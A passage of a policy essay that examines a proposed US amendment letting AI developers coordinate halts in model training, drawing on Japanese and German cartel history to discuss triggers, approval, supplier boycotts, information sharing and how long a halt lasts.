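If a failed safety test triggered the halt, officials could check it more easily than a general claim of danger, just as Japan's officials could check prices more easily than Germany's could predict demand. Latta's amendment covers any "potential" for AI to substantially help with cyberattacks, and current models may already meet that condition. If so, developers could justify a halt at almost any time.

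Under the amendment, developers decide whether to halt, whereas in Japan the Fair Trade Commission had to approve each recession cartel. A competition authority can judge whether a halt is broader than necessary, but it would need a technical agency to tell it whether a model is dangerous. If speed matters, the law could let developers start a halt as soon as they give notice but require them to end it after, say, 30 days unless both agencies approve it.

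The German mesh producer Baustahlgewebe made illegal agreements with outsiders, and AI developers in a joint halt could use suppliers to put pressure on developers outside it. The amendment covers any "non-Federal entities", including chip makers and cloud computing companies, and doesn't clearly limit them to delaying their own work. They might claim protection for an agreement to withhold chips from a developer that kept training. The amendment rules out boycotts only in its provision on sharing information, not in the one on delays. Drafters could close this gap by protecting only limits that developers place on their own training, and leaving it to the government to stop anyone else.

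The developers would need to share test results, the amount of computing covered by the halt, and proof that everyone had stopped. They wouldn't need to discuss prices, customers or the products they planned to release afterwards. An independent auditor could inspect each company's training records and tell the others only whether it had complied.

The public should also know that a halt exists and how long it will last. Japan often published the terms and members of its cartels, but under the amendment the agencies would have to keep the developers' notices secret. Secrecy makes sense for an unrepaired security flaw, but customers who want to challenge a halt need to know its length.

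The amendment sets no maximum length for a halt and no expiry date for the exemption. A safer design would end each halt automatically unless officials found, on new evidence, that the danger remained. The developers should stop meeting at the same time, as the steel beam producers should have done.
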